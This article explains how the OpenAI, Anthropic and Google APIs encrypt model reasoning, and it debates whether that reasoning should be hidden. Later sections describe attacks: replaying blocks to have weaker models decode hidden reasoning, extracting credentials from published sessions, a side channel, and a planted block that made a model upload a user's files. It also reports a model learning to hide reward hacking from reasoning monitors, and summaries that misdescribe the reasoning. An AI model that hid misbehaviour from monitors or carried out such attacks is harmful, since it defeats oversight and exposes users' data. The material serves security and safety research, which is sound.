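# Encrypted and redacted reasoning in language model APIs

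## How an API returns reasoning that its user cannot read

Encrypted reasoning is the practice of returning a language model's reasoning to outside programs in a form that only the model's provider can read. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do this in the APIs for their GPT, Claude and Gemini models. An API lets a developer's program send text to a model and get text back. The practice applies to reasoning models, which write out intermediate work, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The full chain of thought for one response is called a reasoning trace.

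A reasoning trace can be much longer than the answer. Models produce text in tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and a single response may contain from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. In a sample response from OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. The developer pays for all the output tokens but can read at most 162 of them.

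Developers often use these APIs statelessly, which means the API keeps no record between calls and the developer's program (the client) sends the whole conversation each time. Some developers do this to manage the history themselves. Others have an arrangement for zero data retention. OpenAI promises eligible customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request.

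A stateless API does not necessarily have zero data retention, because statelessness concerns what the client has to send, not what the provider keeps. Clients of Anthropic's API send the conversation with every call, but Anthropic still keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

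Encryption is needed when a model stops halfway through a task to call a tool, which is a function that the client runs for it, such as a database search. The response ends with the model's request for the tool. The client runs the tool and calls the API again with the result. To continue the task, the model needs the reasoning that led to the request. A provider that stores nothing no longer has that reasoning, so the client has to keep a copy and send it back. Providers do not want users to read these traces, partly because competitors could train models on them, so the provider encrypts the client's copy and decrypts it when the client returns it. The API object that carries the encrypted trace is called a reasoning block.

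### A weather question in two calls

A worked example in Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* follows one question through both calls:

1. The client sends the question "What's the weather in Paris?" together with the description of a tool, `get_weather`, that takes the name of a city.
2. The server runs the model and returns two blocks. One is the reasoning block, which has a field for readable text and a field for the encrypted trace. The other is a request to run `get_weather` for Paris, with an ID.
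3. The client runs the tool and gets a temperature of 88°F. It calls the API again and sends the original question, both blocks exactly as they arrived, and the temperature, marked with the ID of the tool request.
4. The server decrypts the trace, puts it back into the model's input and runs the model, which answers that the temperature in Paris is 88°F (31°C).

By the second call, the client has a copy of the entire exchange and can read all of it except the reasoning trace. If the client rebuilds the model's message instead of sending it back unchanged, the API can reject the request. The server takes the reasoning only from the encrypted field. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's main guide to the feature, the server ignores any text the client adds to a readable field that came back empty.

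Outside tool use, a client may leave out the reasoning from earlier turns. If the client sends it back, recent models by default keep it in context for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic bills it as input, so the developer pays again for unreadable text that was already billed as output.

### OpenAI's reasoning items

The Responses API, OpenAI's main interface for reasoning models, returns a list of items, including messages, tool requests and reasoning items. A developer can let OpenAI store each response. On the next call, the developer then passes only the last response's ID, in the parameter `previous_response_id`, and the server retrieves the reasoning.

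The stateless alternative is to set the `store` parameter to `false`. Each reasoning item then contains the encrypted reasoning tokens in its `encrypted_content` property, and the client sends the item back with the next call. Customers with zero data retention always work this way, because OpenAI treats `store` as `false` for them even when a request sets it to `true`. In June 2026, a client still had to ask for the encrypted tokens by listing `reasoning.encrypted_content` in its request. OpenAI now returns them by default in stateless mode and accepts the explicit request only for compatibility.

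The encrypted item contains the model's reasoning but not the rest of the conversation, which has confused some developers. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, one developer expected the item to carry enough state to replace the model's previous answer. The developer first passed the encrypted text as a setting of the next call, which the API rejected. Another attempt produced no error, but the model answered as if it had no context. Another user posted code that worked, which appended the whole output of the first call to the original messages and then added the new question.

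OpenAI's API gives models from before GPT-5.6 only the current turn's reasoning by default, while GPT-5.6 models also get any compatible reasoning the client sends back from earlier turns. The API also drops reasoning items in other cases, such as when the client moves them to another organization's account.

A developer can request a readable summary of the reasoning. OpenAI returns one only if the request includes the `summary` parameter, and for its latest models it may first require the developer's organization to verify its identity.

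### Anthropic's thinking blocks

Anthropic's reasoning block is the thinking block, and its two main fields are `thinking`, for readable text, and `signature`. The second name is misleading: the `signature` field holds an encrypted copy of the full trace. What appears in the `thinking` field depends on a setting, `display`:

- With `summarized`, the field contains a reasoning summary. A separate model writes it, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it.
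- With `omitted`, the field is empty. The answer starts to arrive sooner, because the server does not send any reasoning text ahead of it.
- With `updates`, which is still in beta, reasoning stays hidden, but the client can read the short progress notes that some models write between tool calls.

Anthropic charges for the full trace under all of these settings, and none of them returns the raw text.

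Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its full thinking in readable form. With the Claude 4 models, released that May, the API switched to summaries. The opening lines of a Claude 4 summary were more detailed than the rest, and in late 2025 Anthropic still invited customers who needed full traces to contact its sales team. A year after the switch to summaries, Anthropic stopped returning them by default in new models. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the earlier models covered by the current documentation return a summary unless the developer chooses otherwise, while Opus 4.7 and later models return an empty field unless the developer turns summaries on.

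### Redacted thinking

Anthropic's API also hides reasoning for safety reasons. Anthropic said in 2025 that its safety systems occasionally flag part of a model's reasoning. The API then encrypts some or all of the thinking block and returns it as a `redacted_thinking` block, which has an encrypted `data` field and no readable text. The client sends this block back like any other reasoning block, and the server decrypts it so that the model can continue without losing that reasoning.

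A redacted block and a thinking block under the `omitted` setting look similar to a developer because neither contains readable text. The `omitted` setting applies to every trace, and the developer can change it. Redaction depends on what the model wrote, and no setting turns it off. The difference was easier to see on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where a redacted block interrupted reasoning that was otherwise visible. Anthropic suggested a sentence that applications could use to explain the gap to their users.

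It is unclear whether current models still produce redacted blocks. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, also sells access to Claude, and its *Thinking encryption* links redaction to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and states that Claude 4 models do not produce redacted blocks. The likely reason, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), is that Claude 4 encrypts the full trace in the `signature` field anyway, so a special block would add little.

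Anthropic, however, still lists `redacted_thinking` in its current guide, without limiting it to any model. It warns that a program that keeps only `thinking` blocks will silently drop the redacted ones and break the exchange. The oldest models in the guide's table of settings are from the 4.5 generation, so if AWS is right, the warning no longer applies to any model in the table and may be out of date. But Anthropic's guide is newer than AWS's and describes Anthropic's own API, and handling both types does no harm.

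### Google's thought signatures

Google's reasoning block is the thought signature. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes it as an encrypted representation of the model's internal reasoning state, a vaguer phrase than Anthropic's "encrypted copy of the full reasoning". In the Interactions API, the newer of Google's two interfaces, each reasoning step has a signature and may have a summary if the developer has turned summaries on. Google's servers can keep the conversation and handle the signatures, or the client can work statelessly and resend every reasoning step unchanged.

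The older interface attaches the signature to the tool request. If the model requests the weather in Paris and London at once, only the first request carries a signature. According to Google's *Thought signatures* guide, with Gemini 3 models the API rejects a call that omits a required signature. The guide also provides placeholder values that skip the check, for developers who bring in a history from another model. The check therefore seems intended mainly to keep careless clients from losing the model's reasoning.

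### What the encryption does

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to protect their reasoning blocks with authenticated encryption, which hides the text and reveals any change to it. A system can do either without the other.

To keep the reasoning trace secret, the provider encrypts it with a key. Without the key, the encrypted trace looks like random characters. Encryption alone does not prevent tampering. With some ciphers, a person who cannot read a message can still flip a chosen bit in the encrypted version, which flips the same bit in the decrypted text.

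To detect tampering, the provider also uses a secret key to compute a short check value, called a tag, from the encrypted text and attaches it to the block. When the client sends the block back, the server recomputes the tag and rejects the block if the two tags differ. Changing even one character of the encrypted text produces a different tag, and the client cannot compute a valid replacement without the key.

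The provider is both the sender and the recipient of the encrypted block, unlike in most uses of encryption, and the client only carries the block between two calls. Encryption hides the text from the customer who paid for it. The authentication tag stops the customer from passing edited reasoning back to the model as the model's own earlier work. Anthropic says in its guide that the API uses the signature for this second purpose, to verify that Claude generated the block.

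Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking blocks had signatures even though its reasoning was mostly readable, so the signature mattered more as a check than as a way to carry hidden reasoning. Anthropic notes that signatures became much longer with Claude 4. It does not give the reason, but one possible explanation is that the field had served mainly as a check and then also had to carry the trace.

A valid tag shows that nobody has altered a block, but it does not by itself show that the block belongs to the conversation in which it arrives. A provider that wants to prevent replay, the reuse of an unaltered block elsewhere, also has to bind each block to its original context.

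None of the three companies publishes its encryption scheme. Anthropic tells developers to treat the signature as opaque and not to parse it, and OpenAI also calls its reasoning items opaque. Outsiders have learned about the formats largely through experiments such as those in Matthew Green's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). Green, a cryptographer, examined blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that more reasoning produced larger blocks, and that changing any of the encrypted-looking data caused an error. Both findings are consistent with authenticated encryption.

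The details of the encryption are less certain. Green guessed that OpenAI uses Fernet, a public standard that combines a cipher with a tag. A sample block in *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)* fits this guess because it begins with "gAAAAAB", as Fernet tokens made in recent years do. Anthropic's format is more complicated. It has several fields that depend on one another, so nobody can replace one with a field from another block. The length of one field suggests one of two common ciphers, GCM or ChaCha. In tests, Green found no digital signature in the field named "signature".

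Experiments of this kind can show how a server reacts to a block, but not how many keys a company has, how often it changes them or which of its staff and systems can use them. Anthropic does disclose that, for most of its models, a signature made on its own API also works on Amazon's and Google's clouds. The servers behind all three must therefore be able to decrypt the same blocks.

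## Arguments for hiding the reasoning and for showing it

The dispute over hidden reasoning began in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), named three factors in the decision not to show users the raw chain of thought: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the model through its reasoning.

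OpenAI explained only the monitoring argument in any detail. If a model's reasoning is legible and reflects how the model reaches its answers, the company can check it for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. OpenAI argued that this works only if the model can express its thoughts unaltered, so the company cannot train the reasoning to follow its policies or please users. Such reasoning may contain things that OpenAI would not allow in an answer, and the company did not want users to see them.

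OpenAI did not explain what it meant by competitive advantage. The software developer Willison interpreted it as a wish to stop others from training their models on reasoning that OpenAI had invested in, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published on the day of the release.

OpenAI admitted that its decision to hide o1's reasoning had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its answer, and it showed users a model-written summary of the reasoning.

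### Distillation as a safety risk

Anthropic's main stated reason for hiding reasoning is to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert, industrial-scale campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts. These campaigns let a company reproduce a leading model's capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost.

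Anthropic presents distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. It argues that companies have used distillation to build models close to the frontier and released them without comparably strong safeguards, so people could use the copies to do serious harm in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic support page, argues that a system trained on Claude's reasoning can acquire capabilities it would otherwise lack without acquiring Anthropic's protections against misuse. Some protections, such as classifiers that screen requests, run outside the model, so a copy could not learn them from the model's text.

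OpenAI now makes a similar case. In September 2026, its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* argued for protecting reasoning because extracting it can reveal information withheld from the model's answer and can help others reproduce the model's capabilities. Two months later, *Combatting adversarial distillation* treated distillation as a safety and national security issue, and the protection of exact reasoning traces as important for cybersecurity.

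The safety argument could be sincere despite the new emphasis, since the same trace can be both commercially valuable and dangerous in the wrong hands. But a company with only a commercial motive would also hide its traces, so hiding them doesn't show what the motive is. The strength of the safety argument depends on whether traces help someone copy a model much more than answers and summaries do.

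The distillation argument for hiding reasoning is also about bulk collection. A developer who reads twenty traces to find a bug has not copied Claude. But a distillation campaign may use thousands of fake accounts, each of which can look like an ordinary customer, so if Anthropic let every account read a few traces, the campaign could read many.

### Whether monitoring requires secrecy

In October 2026, Google published evidence for one part of OpenAI's monitoring argument, from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalized reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. Because the grader had access to the model's reasoning, the run accidentally penalized what the model wrote there too.

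*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a model that learned to write less about its shortcuts but not to take fewer. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs of hacking are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

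In a comparable run at Google, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

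One small run is weak evidence by itself, but OpenAI has reported the same effect in its own research. Its reasoning models often wrote openly that they intended to subvert a task, and a second language model could flag this. When OpenAI put strong pressure directly on the reasoning during training, models could learn to hide their intent and still misbehave.

These findings are a good reason not to train a model's reasoning, but they do not show that the reasoning must be hidden from users. The pressure in Google's run came from a grader, with no users involved. Reading a trace does not change the model that wrote it, and a provider could show traces to users without training on their reactions.

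A better argument for secrecy concerns the provider's incentives. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) describes OpenAI's worry that disclosure would encourage the company to moderate the reasoning during training, and that the model might then stop writing down its bad thoughts. Customers who see offensive or alarming reasoning will complain, which tempts the provider to train it away. Hiding the reasoning removes this temptation. But a provider could also resist it by adopting a rule against training on reasoning, and it needs such a rule anyway, because Google's accident happened without any pressure from customers.

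It is also not entirely clear how much OpenAI shaped o1's reasoning in training. In the announcement where it ruled out training policy compliance onto the chain of thought, OpenAI also described teaching o1 the company's safety rules and how to reason about them as a safety advance. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI taught the model to consider the rules but did not grade whether its reasoning obeyed them. The announcement does not state whether OpenAI did this.

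A more direct reason to hide reasoning is that it may contain harmful content. A model that has not learned to censor its reasoning may work through dangerous information before refusing a request. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) generally favor wider access to reasoning on safety grounds, but agree that it seems beneficial for a model to be able to consider such information without divulging it.

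A provider may be able to withhold dangerous reasoning without hiding every trace. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic redacted only the flagged passages. Selective redaction fails if the filter misses a dangerous passage, while hiding everything requires no filter. But hiding everything also deprives developers of the reasoning when the risk of a missed passage is small, as with a question about a spreadsheet formula.

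### Debugging and auditing

Developers want to read the reasoning mainly to find out why a model did something. A trace may show that the model misread an instruction, or that it identified the right procedure but cut it short. The developer can then fix the prompt instead of guessing. Willison, who builds software on language models, was unhappy with OpenAI's 2024 decision to hide reasoning for a similar reason. A protest thread on Google's forum, *Massive Regression*, drew more than 100 comments after the detailed reasoning of Gemini models disappeared from AI Studio, Google's web tool for developers.

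The problem is more serious with agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. O'Shei (2026) argues in the blog post *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Someone who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it does something destructive, rather than learning of the problem only from the damage.

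Audits raise a related problem, because an auditor may ask for the reasons behind an action long after the task is over. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* (June 2026), McCanna described looking for the reasoning in the session logs that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves on the user's computer. The log contained a 600-character signature but no reasoning text. McCanna warned developers to know this before promising anyone an audit trail. Developers can still record what an agent received, what it produced and which actions it took, but those records only let an auditor reconstruct what happened, not why.

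Even a full trace would not necessarily explain why a model acted as it did, since its written reasoning does not always reflect what drove its behavior. O'Shei concedes that this reasoning is not completely reliable. But providers cannot easily use this as an argument for hiding it. OpenAI's case for monitoring assumes that the reasoning is faithful enough to reveal misbehavior, and if it is useful to OpenAI's monitors, it should also be useful to a customer's.

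Providers mainly respond to these complaints by offering reasoning summaries. A summary can show the model's general approach, which may be enough to catch a misunderstood request. It is less useful when the error is in a detail it omits, and Panfilov and colleagues found that a considerable number of summaries misrepresented the reasoning. Summaries are also a weak basis for an audit, because the auditor can't compare them with the original reasoning. OpenAI's other remedy, repeating useful ideas in the answer, does little for debugging, because a developer looking for a bug needs the model's mistaken ideas, which are unlikely to be repeated as useful ones.

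Another option is to negotiate access to full traces with Anthropic's sales team, which McCanna understood to require an enterprise agreement. This could solve the problem for a large company with audit obligations. It also makes sense as a defense against distillation, because Anthropic knows who these customers are and can hold them to a contract. It does not help an independent developer, or a small company that has to explain an agent's mistake quickly.

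### Paying for tokens that nobody else can read

Developers also object to paying for reasoning that they cannot read. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, API developers in the early days of o1 paid for every token of reasoning but did not receive even the summary that ChatGPT users saw.

Charging for hidden reasoning tokens is easy to defend, because the provider has to run the model for every token and the customer benefits if the answer is better. The more serious complaint is that customers cannot check what they are paying for. A developer with a readable trace could count the tokens and see whether the model had worked on the problem or gone in circles, but when the trace is hidden, the developer has only the token count that the provider reports.

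A summary of the reasoning does not let customers check what they were charged for it, because the summary's length is a poor guide to the length of the original. Customers who negotiate access to the original could check the charge. For others, the practical check is to compare the cost and quality of answers across models and settings, which can show that a model is poor value but not that a particular bill is correct.

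Measures to protect the reasoning can add to customers' costs. Anthropic's classifiers against distillation sometimes block legitimate requests, and Anthropic may charge for a blocked request even if the model returns nothing, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). The classifiers have a false positive rate below 0.1%, so most customers should rarely have a legitimate request blocked.

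### Moving a conversation elsewhere

A developer who switches to another company's model mid-conversation can transfer the messages, tool results and answers, but not the encrypted reasoning. This loss may hardly matter in a simple chat, but in the middle of a long task the new model has to work out again what the old one had already established.

Developers may not be able to use the reasoning freely even across one company's own interfaces. Chat Completions, OpenAI's older interface, represents a conversation as a list of messages, a format that many other companies' APIs also accept. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *reasoning.encrypted_content support for Chat Completions API?*, a developer asked the company to support encrypted reasoning in Chat Completions too. The developer argued that a request carrying its own encrypted reasoning is stateless, which removes much of the reason to use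 the newer Responses API.

Another user replied that Chat Completions has no place for reasoning items between messages, and that adding one would break existing code. The developer answered that OpenAI had added new kinds of message before, and that clients unable to handle encrypted reasoning could choose not to request it. An optional parameter would not break existing programs, but OpenAI would have to maintain the feature in two interfaces.

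OpenAI's server-side storage spares developers the work of handling reasoning blocks. This suits developers who plan to stay with OpenAI, but it ties the conversation more closely to the company's servers.

The forum thread *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses* describes a user who could not retrieve reasoning in encrypted form because OpenAI's API does not return encrypted content for stored responses. OpenAI had to store the responses because the user relied on a background processing mode that does not work statelessly. As a result, the user could not move a conversation to another project partway through or resume it after 30 days. Storage also does not help customers with zero data retention.

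Panfilov and colleagues mention a simpler alternative that several providers already support. The model reasons before each output, and the provider then deletes the reasoning without storing or returning it. There would be no blocks to move, and every provider would continue from the same readable conversation. But the model would lose its earlier reasoning at every turn, and developers still couldn't read it.

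### The LiteLLM incident

Some developers spread calls for the same model across several accounts or data centers to stay under each one's usage limit. In the thread *How stateless is reasoning.encrypted_content?*, a developer asked whether a conversation could start at OpenAI, continue through the reseller OpenRouter and then move to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Nobody in the thread knew, and nobody had reported a result from trying the sample block that one user had posted for others to test with their own accounts.

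LiteLLM is software that distributes an application's calls among model providers. In February 2026, its users found that Responses API calls could fail when LiteLLM distributed them among deployments that belonged to different organizations. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes what went wrong.

In their example, an application calls GPT-5.1 Codex through LiteLLM, which sends the first call to a deployment in the eastern United States. That deployment returns a reasoning item. The application includes the item in its next call, as it should, but LiteLLM sends that call to a deployment in western Europe that uses another organization's key. The API cannot verify the encrypted content because the organization ID in it does not match, so it rejects the call with an error.

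The failures seemed intermittent because first calls always worked, and they became more frequent as users added deployments. If a router chooses at random among N deployments, each belonging to a different organization, a follow-up call goes to the wrong one with probability (N − 1)/N, which is 50% with two deployments and 80% with five.

LiteLLM already had ways to keep related calls together, but none suited the problem. One relied on the ID of the previous response, which some clients, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex, do not send. Another prevented errors by sending all of a user's calls to the same deployment, but the user then had only that deployment's usage limit instead of the combined limit of several.

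The developers solved this by labeling each reasoning item with the deployment that produced it. When an item comes back, LiteLLM reads the label, removes it and sends the call to that deployment. Calls without encrypted items can still go to any deployment. LiteLLM puts the label both in the item's ID and around the encrypted text, because Codex does not always return the ID.

The first version did not handle responses that arrived piece by piece, as they do in Codex. The pieces contained unlabeled items, and the same error returned. The developers fixed this on March 3.

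Kankute and colleagues attribute the failure to each organization having its own encryption key, but the error message does not establish this. The same failure would have occurred if OpenAI used one key for everyone, put an organization ID inside the encrypted item and compared it with the caller's ID.

The repair restored load balancing for new conversations, but a conversation with encrypted reasoning still depends on the deployment where it started. If that deployment goes down, another organization's deployment cannot continue the conversation with its reasoning intact. OpenAI's own API now drops reasoning from another organization, so the call can succeed, but the model continues without that reasoning. Anthropic has also begun to restrict where reasoning blocks from its newest models can be used, which adds to the integration work.

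### Opening older models first

Some safety researchers want wider access so that more people can watch for misbehavior. Panfilov and colleagues argue that, setting distillation aside and considering only safety, users should be able to read unredacted reasoning, so that oversight doesn't depend on a small group of safety researchers. They also suggest that providers consider eventually turning off encryption for models that are no longer at the frontier.

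Providers can already use other language models to monitor reasoning at a scale that human readers could not match. But outsiders cannot see what these monitors miss or what a company decides to ignore. Users may also have knowledge that helps them catch errors a general monitor might miss. An accountant may notice that a model has invented a tax rule, or a programmer that it has skipped a test without reporting it.

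Showing the reasoning of older models first would reduce the commercial cost, since competitors have less to gain from the reasoning of a superseded model. It would also let the provider test how often users report real problems, how much harmful information gets out, and whether complaints about ugly reasoning lead to pressure to train it away. The provider would have to keep those complaints out of training to preserve the traces' value for monitoring.

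The proposal would help developers less, since they mostly need to understand the models they use now. It would also keep the reasoning of the most capable models hidden, though their misbehavior could do the most damage. Findings from an older model may carry over to its successor if the two were trained similarly, but users would have to take the provider's word that they were.

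## Whether the encryption keeps the reasoning secret

In 2026, researchers recovered hidden reasoning without breaking the encryption. They sent intact reasoning blocks back to the provider, whose servers decrypted them, and then got a model to reveal the contents.

In May 2026, Matthew Green, the cryptographer who examined the block formats, tested whether the APIs of OpenAI and Anthropic would accept blocks that had been altered or moved. Green reported in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that both APIs rejected altered blocks but accepted intact ones out of order, in a different session and even in a different account. OpenAI's API also accepted blocks from one model in a call to another, while Anthropic's was stricter about this. Green inferred that each company probably used a single key for all its customers. If so, that key also protected the reasoning of customers with zero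 data retention.

A server could accept a replayed block without the model using it, and in most of Green's tests the model gave no sign of having read the old reasoning. In one of the exceptions, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number, and when Green replayed the block in a new session on another account, the model produced the same number unprompted. Green could not turn this into a reliable way to extract secrets. If the original instructions told the model to keep something out of its answer, it mostly kept doing so after the replay.

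Green also found a leak that requires no decryption. The size of a block and the model's response time both show roughly how much the model reasoned. If a model reasons for longer when a secret has one value than when it has another, an observer can infer the value. Green demonstrated this on an eight-bit secret, with ten trials per bit. Changing the encryption protocol would not fix this, because the leak comes from the amount of reasoning.

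Green reported both findings to the companies. OpenAI said it could not reproduce them, and Green's scripts reached it too late. Anthropic saw no security implications in replays or side channels, but said it might change its documentation to warn developers. Green found Anthropic's answer reasonable, but advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts.

### Conflicting evidence about OpenAI's account check

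Green's cross-account replay is hard to reconcile with the LiteLLM incident that Kankute and colleagues described three months earlier, in which the API rejected reasoning items because the organization IDs did not match. Other users ran into the same check. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex App*, someone who reached a usage limit while logged in through ChatGPT switched to an API key and could not continue the session. Schmalbach's *Chinese Codex API Resellers Have a New Problem* describes similar failures at services that spread customers' calls over many ChatGPT subscriptions. A July 2026 note in software for such services warns that encrypted reasoning works only with the account that produced it.

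These errors are compatible with a global key, but they do not explain why the organization check did not stop Green. All the failures involved Codex or a Codex model, so OpenAI may have checked only that traffic. But Panfilov and colleagues later decoded a block from GPT-5.2 Codex that they had found online, which a consistent check on Codex should have prevented. The check may have depended on the type of account or the cloud service, or OpenAI may have changed it over time. The reports do not establish which, but they show that the check did not cover every block.

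### Reading a stronger model's reasoning through a weaker one

In an update on August 11, 2026, Green wrote that Panfilov and colleagues had turned the idea into a working attack. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July. A block's validity showed only which company had made it, not which conversation, account or model it belonged to. A company's cheaper models often have weaker training against revealing hidden reasoning than its best ones. If a cheaper model could read a stronger model's block, a user could persuade the cheaper model to write out the contents. The stronger model never received the request, so it could not refuse.

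In most combinations of models, one could read the other's reasoning blocks. Every Gemini model tested could read the blocks of all the others, and the GPT-5.6 models could read those of earlier generations. Among the Claude models, the only exception was Fable 5, whose blocks none of the others tested could read.

To measure how completely the attack recovered the reasoning, Panfilov and colleagues gave each model 120 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. They had no true traces to compare with the recovered text, so they used the number of reasoning tokens the API reported for billing. For each problem, they divided the number of tokens in the recovered text by the reported number, so a complete copy should give a ratio of 1.

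The median ratio was 1.00 for all three companies, according to a summary of the work by Panfilov and colleagues. Between 82% and 89% of the recovered traces were within 5% of the original length, and they contained about five times as much text as the summaries the APIs returned.

Most of the recovered text was probably genuine, because a model inventing the reasoning would be unlikely to produce the right length so often. But a matching length does not prove that the words match, and the weaker model could have paraphrased a passage or made small errors.

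The attack also recovered information that a model had withheld from its answer. In one test, Opus 4.8 gave carmakers harmless advice on preventing theft, while its reasoning discussed the weaknesses that thieves exploit. This undermines one argument for hidden reasoning, that a model can safely think through dangerous material as long as it leaves that material out of its answer.

### Private data in published sessions

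Cross-account replay also put other people's data at risk. Developers sometimes publish logs of agent sessions for others to study or reproduce. They can remove private data from the readable text first, but they cannot inspect the encrypted blocks.

Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 reasoning blocks from 6,708 public sessions on GitHub and Hugging Face. They used a language model to search the recovered text for private information and counted 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private, but because a session can contain many blocks, 4.9% of the sessions leaked at least one real sensitive item.

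Much of the personal data was harmless because it came from benchmarks, in which researchers give an agent an invented person's details. Real users' sessions were more worrying and yielded 62 API keys and 33 passwords. Of the 704 private items from these sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. The model may have taken them from its stored memory of the user, or the user may have deleted them from the readable text before publishing it.

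Attempts to clean up a session often caused the leak. When a user asked an agent to remove private data, the agent listed the data in its reasoning to work out what to remove, and the encrypted block preserved the list.

These figures come from a limited search of public logs. Panfilov and colleagues expect such leaks to be more common in private logs, because agents on a user's own computer or in a live service are more likely to handle sensitive information. They recommend deleting all reasoning blocks before sharing a session. Anyone who has already shared a session with its reasoning blocks should assume that outsiders could have read whatever the model reasoned about.

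Replay could also harm a person who resumed someone else's session. In a proof of concept, Panfilov and colleagues planted a block whose reasoning included an instruction to upload files to an outside server. A model in an unrelated session treated this as its own earlier reasoning and wrote a script that uploaded the user's presentation. The instruction was hidden from the user and from any monitor that read only the visible conversation. Authentication did not prevent the attack because the provider's own model had written the block.

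### Summaries that misdescribe the reasoning

Panfilov and colleagues also compared the recovered traces with the summaries that providers offer in place of the original reasoning. One example is a geometry problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. In the summary, Opus 4.8 works through the problem using the law of cosines and then sets up coordinates. In the recovered trace, the model first recognizes a known competition problem and gives the correct answer, and only then tries to derive it. Someone who read only the summary would think the model had worked out an answer that it had probably remembered.

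Some GPT reasoning consisted of clipped fragments that were hard to follow, and a fluent summary could hide this from the user.

Panfilov and colleagues found the unfaithful summaries by chance and did not measure how common they were. They also compared the summaries with recovered text rather than true traces, so some of the discrepancies could be decoding errors. A decoding error is unlikely to explain the geometry example, since it would hardly put the correct answer at the start.

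### Binding a block to its context

The obvious fix is context binding, which makes a block valid only in the setting it came from. In the simplest version Panfilov and colleagues propose, the provider adds the customer's account ID to the data the authentication tag protects, and the server rejects any block sent from a different account. This would stop strangers from decoding published logs, but customers could still move their own blocks between conversations.

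Preventing that is harder, because developers have good reasons to change a conversation. They may branch it to try two approaches, shorten it to save money or continue it with a cheaper model. If the provider tied every block to the complete transcript, many of these changes would invalidate it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore suggest tying each block only to its session and the block before it:

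*b*ₙ₊₁ = H(user ID ‖ session ID ‖ H(*r*ₙ ‖ *s*₂) ‖ *s*₁)

H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. *r*ₙ is the reasoning in block *n*, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are salts, extra values that go into the hashes. The server puts the result, *b*ₙ₊₁, in the protected data of the next block. A single captured block would then be useless without the rest of its session. Someone could still replay an entire conversation in order, but bulk extraction would be more expensive.

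Panfilov and colleagues also suggest that a server should never accept the same block twice. This would be difficult in a stateless API, because the server would have to record which blocks it had already received and distinguish malicious replays from the client's normal resending.

A provider could avoid the problem by storing the reasoning itself and giving the client only a random ID. The client would have no block to replay, but the provider would need more storage and could not offer the same zero data retention.

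None of these measures protects blocks that people have already published, which contain no record of their context. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers retire the old keys to protect those blocks. This would also break paused sessions that customers still need, so they suggest a transition period in which customers could prove that a session was theirs and get new blocks for it.

### Anthropic's preserved thinking

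Anthropic's repair, preserved thinking, is stricter than the chain that Panfilov and colleagues proposed. It ties a block to everything that came before it in the conversation. Anthropic describes three checks:

| What the API checks | When the model can use the block | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Preceding text | The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and earlier messages are unchanged | The API returns an error, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that |
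| Model | The model is one that may read blocks from the model that wrote this one | The API drops the block without an error |
| Account | The block comes from the same account or a linked one | The API drops the block without an error |

The check on preceding text applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there.

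The account check covers only Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. One of Anthropic's reasons for the check is that a shared or leaked transcript can contain private information that nobody can see, a risk the company had not recognized in its reply to Green. The check also makes it harder for distillers to move collected transcripts to new accounts after Anthropic bans the old ones.

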